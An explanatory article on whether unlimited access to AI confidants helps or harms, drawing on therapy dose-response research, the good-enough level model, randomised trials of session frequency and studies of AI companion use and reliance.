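# Does unlimited access to an AI confidant help or harm? Evidence from therapy dose, crisis lines and AI studies

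## What an AI confidant is, and what dose means in talking therapy

An AI confidant is any AI system that a person talks to about feelings or personal problems. It may be a companion app built for lasting emotional relationships, such as Replika or Character.AI, a mental health support tool, or a general assistant such as ChatGPT. People can talk to any of these at any hour, as often and for as long as they like, which no therapist or helpline has offered. Whether such access helps or harms is an open question. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* and found that 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% said they do more to help, and 27% did not know.

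It is hard to tell whether unlimited access to an AI confidant helps or harms. For example, someone who wakes at one in the morning with a flutter in the chest might ask an AI whether it could be serious. The answer is kind and sensible, and the person feels better, but forty minutes later they ask again in slightly different words. By morning they have had six such exchanges. None of the answers was wrong and each brought some relief, yet the worry kept coming back. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a first-person account of three years of turning to ChatGPT during panic attacks, describes the same pattern, in which an answer could reassure the writer and still leave them wanting to check again.

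About one US adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Higher figures usually rest on looser definitions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found 33% in Britain with a broader question about the past year. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but that group includes people who had only amused themselves with a chatbot. In the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, so research on companion apps covers a small and probably unusual part of these users.

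### Dose, and how it differs from availability

The word "dose" comes from pharmacology. In research on talking therapy, it commonly means the number of sessions a patient receives, and "response" means measured improvement (Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett, 2019, *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*). But the number of sessions leaves out a lot. *Psychosocial interventions to support parenting among parents with cancer*, a review of 53 studies, divides dosage into the number of sessions, how often they take place, and the period they cover. *The dose of behavioral interventions to prevent and treat childhood obesity* adds the length of each session and multiplies it by the number of sessions, so twelve one-hour sessions over six months make 12 contact hours.

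Dose is the amount of contact, described by the number of sessions, their length, their frequency per week and the period they cover. Spacing is the time between sessions. Total contact is the number of hours across all sessions, however they are spaced.

These quantities can vary independently, so researchers have reason to test them separately. *Amount and frequency of psychotherapy as predictors of treatment* (2024), for example, examined the number of sessions, weeks of treatment, total contact time and sessions per week as separate predictors of how well therapy for depression works. Suppose Ruth and Tom each have sixteen 45-minute sessions with a therapist, Ruth twice a week and Tom once a week. *Frequency and change mechanisms of psychotherapy among depressed patients* sets out the plan for a similar comparison, a trial of twice-weekly and weekly therapy that allows both groups the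 same maximum number of sessions. The table compares Ruth and Tom with the person with the flutter in the chest, assuming the bad nights go on for a few weeks.

| | Ruth | Tom | The night-time worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 16 | 16 | 144 |
| Length of each | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Frequency | 2 a week | 1 a week | 6 a night |
| Usual gap | 3 or 4 days | 7 days | under an hour, then a day |
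| Period | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 24 nights |
| Total contact | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

All three have had 12 hours of conversation, so they would look identical in a study that recorded only total contact. But a person can only learn to do things without help in the gaps between conversations, and the worrier's gaps at night are less than an hour long.

Availability is how freely a person may make contact, regardless of how much they do. For Ruth and Tom, the therapist's diary limits both availability and dose. Among the things people become attached to, De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, counts objects, pets and AI companions as available on demand, but not other humans. An AI confidant is therefore about equally available to nearly everyone, but people differ greatly in dose. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and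 AI 2026*, found that 4% of US adults use chatbots almost constantly (for any purpose), while about half never use them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, report on 130 Replika and Character.AI users who gave researchers their chat histories. The median user had 47 turns of conversation on record, but a handful of very heavy users raised the mean to 439.

Studies that compare heavy users with light users measure the effect of dose. To measure the effect of *availability*, researchers would have to compare people who have free access with people who lack it, and include those who have access but hardly ever use it. An AI confidant also has no intended dose, because nobody plans how much a person will talk to it. The childhood obesity review, by contrast, could use the hours each programme had planned, because planned and received amounts correlated at 0.95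 in the 41 studies that allowed a check.

### Reliance and dependence

Reliance is regular use of a source of support, and it may be harmless or useful. Dependence is a persistent or growing need for that source despite little benefit, loss of control or loss of other support. Nguyen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call emotional reliance on an AI "not inherently problematic" and use "overreliance" for when it becomes, for instance, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. They don't define overreliance by intensity alone, because that would require deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

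A clear case of reliance would be an office worker who talks to an AI about the workday on the train home, feels calmer for it, and still calls a sister every Sunday. If the phone breaks, the worker is annoyed but copes. Many users may be in roughly this position. In a small Verasight survey of 353 people in September 2025, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, about three-quarters of those who had used AI for emotional support said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost it, and 17% said they would not.

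The clearest cases of dependence come from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who have distressing, unwanted thoughts and perform acts called compulsions to relieve the distress. The relief is brief, and over time performing the compulsion tends to make the disorder worse. Asking others for reassurance is a common compulsion. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for OCD and found people who had moved this habit to ChatGPT. Some begged for advice on how to stop, and one compared the habit to an addiction. Another still needed reassurance but supposed that friends now thought the illness had improved, because the questions no longer went to them. However, one poster maintained that reassurance from an AI always ended the spiral. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not sample them at random, and the claim that reassurance worsens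 OCD also rests on earlier research, mostly about human helpers. Still, the mechanism is well understood, and it is a concern with an AI that people can ask for reassurance as often as they like.

Asking six questions on one bad night would not make the night-time worrier dependent, but asking six a night for 24 nights would look a lot like dependence if the worry had not eased by the end.

The definitions are harder to apply to some people. One respondent told Elon University of living a very isolated life because of poor health and added, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." Suppose this person is housebound, talks to an AI every day and is content. This would be reliance under the definition above, because the need is persistent but brings a benefit, and the person had lost other company through illness before using the AI. Other measures could lead to a different classification.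 *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) grades conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on a scale from people who function normally without access to people who cannot function without it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire, counts agreement that an AI plays "an indispensable role in my emotional life" towards emotional dependence. A contented housebound person might well agree with that statement, as might anyone asked the same about a spouse.

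Whether daily conversation with an AI helps or harms someone seems to depend on what it replaces. It looks like a gain if the person would otherwise have no one to talk to. But if a neighbour has stopped visiting because the visits no longer seem needed, the person has lost other support, and contentment could hide that loss for a long time. A questionnaire only about feelings towards the AI cannot distinguish these two cases.

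The same difficulty affects counts of how common dependence is. Nguyen and colleagues found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of 114 conversations, and harm that they could trace to the AI relationship in 10.5%. The two most frequent behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up over 60% of all instances. Saying that one no longer needed to talk to others came up five times, and compulsive return once. However, chat logs are a poor place to look for compulsive return. Where the logs had usable dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day. The study shows that people often confide in these systems and treat them as company, but it is much weaker evidence of how many cannot stop using them.

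### Self-selection and random assignment

Suppose 100 people with mild depression stop therapy after four sessions and 80 of them recover. Another 100 people, all with severe depression, stay for twenty sessions and 40 recover, but only 20 would have recovered if they had stopped after four. The extra sessions doubled the recovery rate of the people who had them. But the clinic's records will show a recovery rate of 80% after short therapy and 40% after long therapy, and a careless reader would conclude from them that therapy becomes harmful somewhere after the fourth session.

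People choose their own dose, often because of how well or ill they are, so dose and outcome can be correlated without one causing the other. This self-selection is the main obstacle to interpreting evidence about dose. Researchers who favour the good-enough level model, for instance, treat a long course of therapy as a sign that the patient was hard to treat. Statistical adjustment helps to the extent that researchers have measured the right things. *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* recommends accounting for how complex a case was at the start and how symptoms have changed since. Only five of the 26 studies of routine care that Robinson and colleagues reviewed adjusted adequately for all the likely confounding factors, meaning outside influences on both dose and outcome.

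With AI confidants the problem is probably worse, because people can start a conversation whenever they feel bad, without a fee or a waiting list. Lonely people may talk to an AI more *because* they are lonely, which would make heavy use look harmful. Bias can also make use look helpful. People who get nothing from an AI stop using it, so a survey of current users misses them. People also seek help on their worst nights, and the next night is usually better whatever they do, so the AI gets credit for the improvement. In the Elon University survey, 77% of companion users say they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI. That figure could reflect any of these biases as well as a real benefit.

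Random assignment removes the choice by letting chance decide who gets which dose. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the dose caused the difference. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how hard an AI tried to form a social bond with each participant, and whether the two talked about personal matters or politics.

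Randomisation protects only the comparison that researchers randomised. *Amount and frequency of psychotherapy* pooled 176 trials that each assigned patients at random to therapy or a control group. But session frequency was not randomised across trials, and a trial with two sessions a week may differ from one with weekly sessions in many other ways. The paper therefore calls its findings correlational, and the strong link it first found between frequency and benefit was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other features of the studies. Another limit, which matters a great deal for AI, is that the cleanest evidence concerns doses that researchers assigned, while the worry is mostly about doses that people choose themselves. Someone whom a researcher asks to chat for ten minutes every weekday is in a different position from someone who reaches for the phone at one in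 the morning.

Trials usually report their results as an effect size (d or g), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point difference between groups is an effect size of 0.5. Researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

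### What would count as help, and what as harm

Users' approval can't settle whether an AI confidant helps or harms them. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Relief straight after a conversation is also a weak guide, since the OCD posters felt plenty of relief. Five other outcomes matter more than approval or immediate relief.

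The most familiar outcome is symptoms, such as scores for depression or anxiety, which should fall over weeks and not just for the next half hour. Loneliness is another, and studies should measure it separately from time spent with people, since an AI could make someone feel less lonely while removing the reason to go out. Researchers call it displacement when time with the AI replaces time with people or other useful activity. If loneliness falls while displacement grows, the result is mixed, and how to weigh it depends on whether the human company was good and whether it would still be available later.

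The night-time worrier most needs to be able to cope alone, which is also the outcome studies can most easily miss. *Can I Trust My Body?* proposes that designers aim for "closure", meaning that the AI should help a person stop repeatedly checking or asking. To test for this, researchers would have to follow what the person does after the chat ends and in later episodes, because continued use of the chatbot could mean either that it works or that it doesn't. De Freitas describes a related benefit using attachment theory, in which a good attachment figure serves as a "secure base" from which a person can explore and manage independently. De Freitas looks for several signs of attachment in users of AI companions, and this one has the least evidence.

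Finally, distress when access ends counts as a harm, though it does not prove dependence, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. Replika users whom De Freitas cites expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, but less than a beloved pet. The weight this distress deserves depends partly on how likely the loss is, and companies do alter and close these products. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

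## Clinic records: how improvement relates to the number of sessions

Much of the research on therapy dose uses the records of ordinary clinics, where patients fill in questionnaires about their distress and stop coming at different times. The usual starting point is a 1986 paper by Kenneth Howard and three colleagues, who pooled 15 studies with 2,431 patients. 30% of clients had measurably improved after two sessions, 41% after four, 53% after eight and 75% after 26, according to *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Stulz, Lutz and colleagues, 2013). Howard's group used such figures to propose the dose-effect model, in which each extra session adds benefit, but less than the one before.

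### Howard's curve

The model describes the share of improved patients with a probit curve in the logarithm of the number of sessions. Suppose every patient needs some number of sessions before improvement shows on a questionnaire, and that the logarithms of these numbers form a bell curve. The share of patients who have improved after n sessions is then the part of the bell to the left of log n:

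share improved = Φ(a + b × log₂ n)

Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve to the left of a point x standard deviations from the middle. The logarithm is base 2, so b is how many standard deviations the point moves each time the number of sessions doubles.

Two published points, 53% improved after 8 sessions and 75% after 26, are enough to calculate a and b. On a normal curve, 53% corresponds to 0.075 standard deviations above the mean, and 75% to 0.674. Going from 8 sessions to 26 takes 1.70 doublings, so b = (0.674 − 0.075) / 1.70 = 0.352. Going from one session to 8 takes three doublings, so a = 0.075 − 3 × 0.352 = −0.98.

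| Sessions | Share improved on the curve | Published share | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per extra session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | | | |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 39% | 41% | 13 points | 6.3 points |
| 8 | 53% | 53% (used in the fit) | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| 16 | 67% | | 14 points | 1.7 points |
| 32 | 78% | | 12 points | 0.7 points |
| 64 | 87% | | 9 points | 0.3 points |

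The fit did not use the published figures for two and four sessions, but the curve comes within four points of both. Each doubling of the number of sessions, up to 32, adds between 10 and 14 points. But each doubling takes twice as many sessions as the one before, so the gain per session falls from 10 points to less than one. Howard's group suggested 26 sessions as a rational limit for this reason.

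The numbers also depend on what counts as improvement. A patient has *reliably improved* if their score has improved by more than measurement error would explain, and has *recovered* if the score has also moved from the range typical of patients into the range typical of everyone else. In Stulz and colleagues' study, 63% of clients reliably improved but only 42% recovered. *Patient-focused research* (2001), an analysis of over 10,000 patients, estimated that it took 21 sessions for half of patients to achieve clinically significant improvement, compared with about eight sessions in Howard's figures, and more than 40 for 75% to do so.

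We can't tell from the clinic data how to count sessions for somebody who talks to an AI every day, and the estimated chance of improvement depends on the count. If each of the night-time worrier's 144 exchanges counts as a session, the formula gives a 94% chance of improvement. If each of the 24 nights counts as one, it gives 74%. If we go by total contact, the worrier had the same dose as Ruth or Tom, who each had 16 sessions, and the formula gives 67%. The clinic data can't show which count is right because several things increase together with the number of sessions. Sixteen weekly sessions also mean 12 hours with a therapist, four months in which some people would have got better anyway, and fifteen week-long gaps in which to try things out.

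Even with an agreed unit, the curve would be a poor guide at high doses. Because b is positive, the curve can only rise, so it could not fit a decline if very heavy use made people worse. For 1,000 chats, it gives a 99% chance of improvement. Stulz and colleagues also modelled only the first 20 sessions and warn that their findings may not hold beyond that.

### The best dose in routine services

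Robinson and colleagues looked for an "optimal dose" in their 26 studies of routine care. They define it as a range that starts at the number of sessions by which at least half of the patients who will respond have done so, and ends when more sessions bring no further improvement. For common mental health problems, the range was 4 to 26 sessions. For guided self-help, a lighter treatment in which patients work through materials with some support, the range was only 4 to 6 sessions. In nearly all the studies that could show a curve, the gains from additional sessions shrank as treatment went on.

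Differences between the patients explain some of this wide range. One study estimated that half the patients would need 54 sessions to recover, but it covered only 29 adults, all seen by one therapist in private practice, and two-thirds of them also had a personality disorder. Among 58 people in cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, symptoms first fell clearly at session 15, and the gains became small after about session 25. Among 164 outpatients with eating disorders, the length of treatment was not linked to the outcome, though people who had improved by session 8 were more likely to have recovered by the end. Twenty people with intellectual disabilities did about equally well with 8, 16, and 24 or more sessions, but a study that small could easily have missed a difference.

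The number of sessions people need also depends on the kind of problem. In a study of 854 patients, the typical patient needed 5 sessions to recover from acute symptoms and 14 for chronic ones. Fewer than half had recovered from long-standing personality problems after 52 sessions. So someone who wants to get through a bad month may do best with a quite different number of sessions from someone who wants to stop mistrusting everybody, even if they start with the same total score.

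A more awkward problem with the 4-to-26 range is that services often decide in advance how long therapy will last. In a survey of American college counselling, 95% of the centres used a ten-session model, and the improvement rate was highest at session 10. A clinic that stops nearly everyone at ten sessions can't find out how they would have done after twenty. More than half of the 26 studies took place in university counselling or training centres, and in 18 of them trainees treated all or most of the patients.

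Robinson and colleagues excluded randomised trials because these usually fix the length of treatment, and they needed lengths that varied. As a result, none of the studies had a control group. Some of the early improvement, including part of the steep early rise that Howard found, could have happened without therapy as people recovered from a bad period.

### The good-enough level model

A clinic's overall improvement curve can flatten even if each patient's progress doesn't slow down. Barkham, Rees and colleagues showed this in 1996 in *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression*. Individual clients' progress tended to follow a straight line when plotted session by session, but the combined data formed the familiar curve. This led to the good-enough level model, in which people improve at different speeds and stop therapy when they have improved enough. Progress therefore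 determines the length of therapy, rather than the other way round as in the dose-effect model. This adjustment of length to need is called responsive regulation.

A small example shows how the curve can arise. Suppose 300 clients will each feel well enough to stop therapy once their distress score has fallen by 12 points. A hundred improve by 6 points a session and leave after 2 sessions, another hundred improve by 2 points a session and leave after 6, and the last hundred improve by half a point a session and leave after 24. Each client improves at a constant pace until they leave, and their score then stays the same.

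| Sessions | Who is still coming | Average fall per session across all 300 | Share well enough by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | fast, medium and slow | 2.83 points | 33% |
| 3–6 | medium and slow | 0.83 points | 67% |
| 7–24 | slow | 0.17 points | 100% |

The average improvement per session drops to about a seventeenth, although nobody's progress has slowed. A manager who saw only the averages might conclude that therapy stops working after session 6 and cap it there. The slow improvers would then improve by only 3 points instead of 12.

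The example also explains a finding that would otherwise look absurd, that the number of sessions seems to make no difference to success. If the manager sorts the clients by how many sessions they had, the success rate is 100% at 2 sessions, at 6 and at 24, even though every client needed every session. If the records also include a hundred people who gave up after two sessions because therapy was doing nothing for them, success at two sessions falls to 50% and stays at 100% for longer treatments. Longer therapy then looks better only because the records include the people who gave up, since neither the therapy nor anyone's response to it has changed.

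### Do longer treatments have better results?

Real clinic records also show lower recovery rates among patients who had more sessions. Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, studied British primary care patients who had between 1 and 12 sessions. Among the 1,472 who began with scores in the clinical range, 88% of those who had one session recovered, compared with 62% of those who had twelve. The correlation between the number of sessions and the recovery rate was −0.91.

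That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the percentages of twelve groups and leaves out the variation between patients within each group. The one-session group was probably also small. In a later set of British records, about 1% of the patients who had 1 to 12 sessions stopped after one. If the same was true in 2006, the 88% would come from about 16 people.

The later records are much larger, covering 26,430 patients from 50 services, including the National Health Service, universities, charities and workplace counselling. Overall, 60% recovered. The rate after one session was 63%, far below the 88% in the earlier records. It was 68% after three sessions, then declined gently to 57% after twelve and 53% after twenty. The figures for long treatments are fairly rough, since only 216 people had exactly twenty sessions and 97 had twenty-five.

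This slight decline in recovery rates may reflect how distressed patients were at the start, rather than long therapy working less well. On a distress scale from 0 to 40, patients who had three sessions went from 18.0 to 7.7 on average, and patients who had twenty went from 20.5 to 10.4. Both groups improved by about 10 points, but patients had to finish below 10 to count as recovered, and those who start higher are less likely to reach that threshold with the same improvement.

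All these British figures cover only patients with planned endings, meaning that the patient and therapist agreed to stop or completed a planned course. The larger set came from a database of 104,474 people. Nearly half had filled in a questionnaire at the start but none at the end, in many cases because they stopped coming, and another 4,716 had filled in both but had no planned ending. After these and other exclusions, a quarter of the database remained. People who leave without telling anyone have sometimes got better, but on average they have probably gained less. The recovery rate of 63% after one session therefore covers only people who came once, agreed that once was enough, and filled in a second form.

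A planned ending also doesn't always mean that the patient had improved enough. Many of the services offered a fixed number of sessions, most often six, though they applied the limit flexibly. More than a fifth of the patients finished at exactly six sessions, and 58% of them recovered, compared with 64% of those who stopped at five and 61% of those who stopped at seven. This dip is consistent with some patients leaving at six because their sessions had run out.

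American records show the opposite pattern. Stulz and colleagues studied 6,375 clients, 94% of them at college counselling centres, who had at least three sessions and no external limit on how long they could stay. They included clients whether or not their treatment ended as planned. Recovery rose from 32% of clients who had three sessions to 63% of those who had 18 to 20, then fell to just under half for longer treatments. Some clients who left after three sessions had presumably given up.

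*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) found 15 relevant studies, five of which reported how the length of treatment correlated with recovery. The pooled correlation was −0.63 in the three studies that included only planned endings and +0.47 in the two that included all endings. Across all five it was −0.24, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be well above or well below zero.

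The way therapy ended plausibly explains the split, and Bone and colleagues favour this explanation, but the country or the kind of service could also explain it. All three studies with planned endings were British and included services that tended to limit therapy to six sessions, while the other two used mainly American college counselling centres. With only five studies, we can't separate these effects from the effect of counting dropouts.

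### Whether anyone's own progress slows

The 300 imaginary clients show that a flattening curve can arise from people leaving at different times. Stulz and colleagues could check whether this happens in practice because their clients answered a questionnaire at every session. They sorted the clients into 14 groups by length of treatment and looked at each group's path separately. If everyone in a group stays for the same number of sessions and improves in a straight line, the group's average must also be a straight line, even if some clients improve faster than others. In all 14 groups, a flattening curve fitted better than a straight line.

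So early leavers cannot be the whole explanation. Some clients must have improved more slowly as therapy went on, or made sudden gains that were more common near the beginning. But the same data support the other half of the good-enough level model, because clients who stayed for less time improved faster. Bone and colleagues report that all nine studies that examined the speed of change found this on overall measures of distress.

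It is still unclear how individual patients improve over the course of therapy. Several studies found that improvement slowed as sessions went on in short treatments but was steadier in long ones. Robinson and colleagues describe an analysis of 10,854 patients in which three-quarters fit neither pattern. These patients improved until about session 5, plateaued until about session 11, and then improved again, so any who stopped during the plateau because they or their therapist thought progress had ended would have stopped too soon.

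Bone and colleagues propose "boundaried responsive regulation" to combine the two models. In this view, people stay in therapy for as long as they need, which varies a great deal, but most of those who improve do so within a predictable range, usually under 20 sessions in these services. Fairly direct evidence for combining the models comes from an American study of 17,490 students, in which the best-fitting statistical model let the number of sessions and improvement affect each other. But the number of sessions was a poor guide to how much any one student would change. Even when fitted with a flattening curve, it explained only 0.4% of the differences in how much students changed.

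How ill people are at the start does not predict the length of their therapy well either. Across five studies with 41,515 patients, the correlation was 0.15, so initial severity accounted for about 2% of the variation in length. Adjusting for first scores is therefore unlikely to remove self-selection, because the questionnaire did not measure most of what makes one person stay for four sessions and another for twenty.

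### When to stop

A service with limited places can use these records to decide how many sessions to offer and when to review progress. Fewer than 10% of patients in brief group courses in primary care recovered in under four sessions, so Robinson and colleagues recommend offering at least four. They also suggest a formal review of progress at session 4 in guided self-help and at session 8 in ordinary therapy. Designers of AI products could add similar reviews. Patients who have not reliably improved by session 26 are more likely to be people whom the therapy will not help.

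A patient at session 26 cannot use that last prediction to work out what would happen if they stopped, because the records contain only the choice each person made. Some patients who seem stuck may be improving slowly with a long way to go, and for others the sessions may be preventing a decline. Because patients chose when to stop, the records can't show which patients these are. The effect of leaving early is just as uncertain, since people who stopped after three sessions with good scores might have done even better with six.

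People may also judge "good enough" on narrow grounds. In one study reviewed by Bone and colleagues, students tended to leave therapy early when their general wellbeing had improved, whether or not their symptoms or daily functioning had. Perhaps they were right to leave, since people come to therapy for different reasons. But most clinic records stop at the last session, and Robinson and colleagues call the evidence on how long improvement lasts "paltry".

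Responsive regulation also depends on some pressure to stop. Patients weigh another session against travel, time off work and perhaps a fee, and many have a therapist who will bring up ending treatment. An AI confidant removes most of those burdens, and often nobody brings up stopping. A person who would have ended therapy at a good-enough level might keep talking to an AI long after reaching it, whether or not that does any harm. Long use would then be a weaker sign of slow improvement than long treatment is in a clinic.

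Knowing that therapy will end soon may change how people use the time. In the 1996 study, the 212 depressed clients were randomly assigned to 8 or 16 sessions. Bone and colleagues report that by session 8, more of the clients with the shorter limit had recovered on a depression questionnaire, though they were not ahead on a measure of problems with other people. A deadline may make clients and therapists get to the point sooner, and unlimited access would lose that benefit.

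## Trials that assigned the amount and spacing of therapy

Few researchers have randomly assigned the number or spacing of therapy sessions instead of leaving these to patients or services. *Frequency and change mechanisms of psychotherapy among depressed patients* sets out the plan for the most direct test of session frequency, a Dutch trial that recruited patients at nine specialist mental health centres between 2014 and 2018.

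### Once or twice a week

The trial randomly assigned 200 adults with depression to sessions once or twice a week. About half of each group had cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The others had interpersonal psychotherapy, which works on relationships, grief and major life changes. Everyone could have up to 20 sessions of 45 minutes. The first 16 were meant to take eight weeks in the twice-weekly group and 16 weeks in the weekly group, and both groups could then have four more fortnightly sessions. In practice, the average gap between sessions was 4.7 days in the twice-weekly group and 9.0 days in the weekly group.

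Patients rated their depression on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 63, where 29 or more means severe depression, and averaged 34.7 at entry. Six months after the start of treatment, the twice-weekly group had improved by 3.85 points more than the weekly group, an effect size of 0.55. Among patients who received CBT, the estimated average fell from 32.6 to 20.7 with twice-weekly sessions and from 31.1 to 23.0 with weekly sessions. The advantage of twice-weekly sessions did not differ detectably between the two kinds of therapy.

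These averages also show that 3.85 points is a difference in improvement, not in final scores. The twice-weekly patients finished only 2.3 points lower because they had begun therapy about 1.5 points higher. The effect size of 0.55 is also somewhat high. It implies a standard deviation of 7 points (3.85 / 0.55), which came from the statistical model. The patients' actual scores at the first session had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points, which gives an effect size of about 0.37.

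More of the twice-weekly patients improved by at least 9 points, the trial's threshold for reliable change (60% against 44% with CBT, and 53% against 32% with interpersonal psychotherapy). Only 18% to 33% of patients in the four groups got fully well, defined as a score of 9 or less, and the trial did not show a difference between the two frequencies on this measure.

Sixteen patients dropped out of twice-weekly therapy and 32 out of weekly therapy. Loss of interest may explain only part of this difference, because patients were counted as dropouts for several reasons. Of these 48 people, 14 withdrew or lost touch, 9 never started, and 20 switched to another treatment or changed their antidepressants before session 12. The other five had sessions at the wrong frequency or had no therapist. Weekly patients also took about twice as long to reach session 12, so they had more time to leave or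 change treatment.

The biggest limitation is that the twice-weekly group also had a shorter course of therapy, lasting 113 days on average compared with 170 in the weekly group. At the six-month assessment, the typical twice-weekly patient had been out of therapy for about two months, while the typical weekly patient had only just finished. This was unavoidable because the number of sessions was the same, but it means the trial can't separate the effect of closer sessions from that of a shorter course.

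The twice-weekly group had slightly more sessions, an average of 16.5 compared with 14.7 in the weekly group, according to *Cost-effectiveness of twice-weekly versus once-weekly sessions* (Bosmans, Bruijniks and colleagues, 2023). Adjusting for the total did not change the main result. Patients rated all the outcomes themselves and knew which group they were in. The twice-weekly group also filled in the depression questionnaire more often during the first months, which may itself lower scores.

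### The same patients two years later

The advantage did not last. *Long-term outcomes of once weekly v. twice weekly sessions of cognitive behavioral* (Bruijniks, Hollon and colleagues, 2024) followed the patients until 24 months after treatment began.

| Months since start | Extra improvement with two sessions a week | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.85 points | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3.17 points | 0.42 |
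| 12 | 0.72 points | 0.09 |
| 24 | 1.46 points | 0.15 |

The differences at 12 and 24 months were not statistically significant. Both groups kept improving after therapy ended, and the weekly group largely caught up. Relapse rates did not differ reliably, but only 56 patients had responded well enough to be able to relapse, so the trial could have missed a sizeable difference.

By 24 months, 37.5% of the depression scores were missing. About half the patients had received further mental health care (47% in the weekly group, 53% in the twice-weekly group), which could have hidden a lasting effect of the original therapy. Still, the most natural reading is that more frequent sessions sped up patients' improvement but didn't change their long-term outcome.

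Feeling better sooner is worth something to a person with severe depression, but it is hard to say how much. Bosmans and colleagues estimated that over the first year the twice-weekly patients gained 0.017 quality-adjusted life-years (a measure that combines length and quality of life), or about six days in full health. The uncertainty range included a loss. Average costs to society were €2,065 higher per person, also with wide uncertainty.

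### Comparing one trial with another

The Dutch researchers chose the size of their trial expecting an effect of about 0.45. That number came from *How much psychotherapy is needed to treat depression?* (2013), which pooled 70 studies comparing individual therapy with a control group, with 5,403 patients in total. For the same total number of sessions, effect sizes were 0.45 higher with two sessions a week than with one. The total number of sessions made little difference, and that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other features of the studies.

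The 2024 update, the analysis of 176 trials mentioned in the first section, covered 15,158 people. It found no link between the benefit of therapy and either the number of sessions or total contact. A second weekly session was associated with an effect size 0.596 higher. Each extra week of treatment was associated with an effect size 0.014 lower, which would add up to about 0.17 over twelve weeks. Neither association remained statistically significant after adjusting for study characteristics. In *Psychotherapy frequency more crucial than session count, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024), Marketa Ciharova, who led the analysis, said the team had not expected this because it contradicted both the 2013 analysis and the Dutch trial.

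Such an association could appear even if session frequency had no effect. Suppose depression scores fall by 10 points with therapy in every trial, however often patients come, and that scores have a standard deviation of 10. The twice-weekly trials happen to compare therapy with a waiting list, on which people improve by 3 points, while the weekly trials compare it with usual care, on which people improve by 7. The effect size is then 0.7 in the twice-weekly trials and 0.3 in the weekly ones, and pooling them would make the second weekly session appear to add 0.4.

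Adjusting for the type of control group would remove this error, but not one caused by something the trials did not report, such as how well trained their therapists were. The Dutch trial was far smaller than the pooled analyses, but it is better evidence about frequency because both its groups came from the same clinics and had therapists who followed the same manuals. The loss of significance in the larger analysis removes most of the support that analysis seemed to give for an effect of frequency, though it does not prove that frequency has no effect. Ciharova's advice to keep therapy short and, where more sessions are necessary, to hold them as often as possible goes further than the adjusted results support.

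*Dose-response relationship in cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* (2024) pooled 72 randomised trials with 7,377 participants and fitted cubic splines, a type of flexible smooth curve, to the relationship between the number of sessions and the change in symptoms. Symptoms improved strongly over the first eight sessions of CBT and more slowly after that, much as in the clinic records behind the dose-effect model. This does not necessarily conflict with the 176-trial analysis, which found that the number of sessions made no difference. That analysis subtracted the improvement of a control group, whereas the curve shows all change since the start of treatment, including any that would have happened without therapy.

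Averages over many trials can also hide groups of people who need more therapy. People with chronic depression may be one such group, according to a commentary on the 2013 analysis on The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research.

### Shorter against longer therapy

*The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* (Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2023) reviews only trials that randomly assigned people to a shorter or longer version of the same therapy. It covers 19 trials with 3,447 participants, found by searching more than 31,000 records. The table shows five of the comparisons. The last column shows whether, by the reviewers' calculation, a trial had enough people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in symptoms.

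| Problem and therapy | People | Shorter version | Longer version | Enough people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic disorder, CBT | 29 | 5 sessions in 12 weeks | 12 sessions in 12 weeks | No |
| PTSD, prolonged exposure | 40 | 60-minute sessions | 90-minute sessions | No |
| Depression, psychodynamic therapy | 103 | 8 sessions in 8 weeks | 16 sessions in 24 weeks | No |
| Mood and anxiety disorders, psychodynamic therapy | 229 | 20 weeks | 3 years | Yes |
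| Borderline personality disorder, dialectical behaviour therapy | 240 | 6 months | 12 months | Yes |

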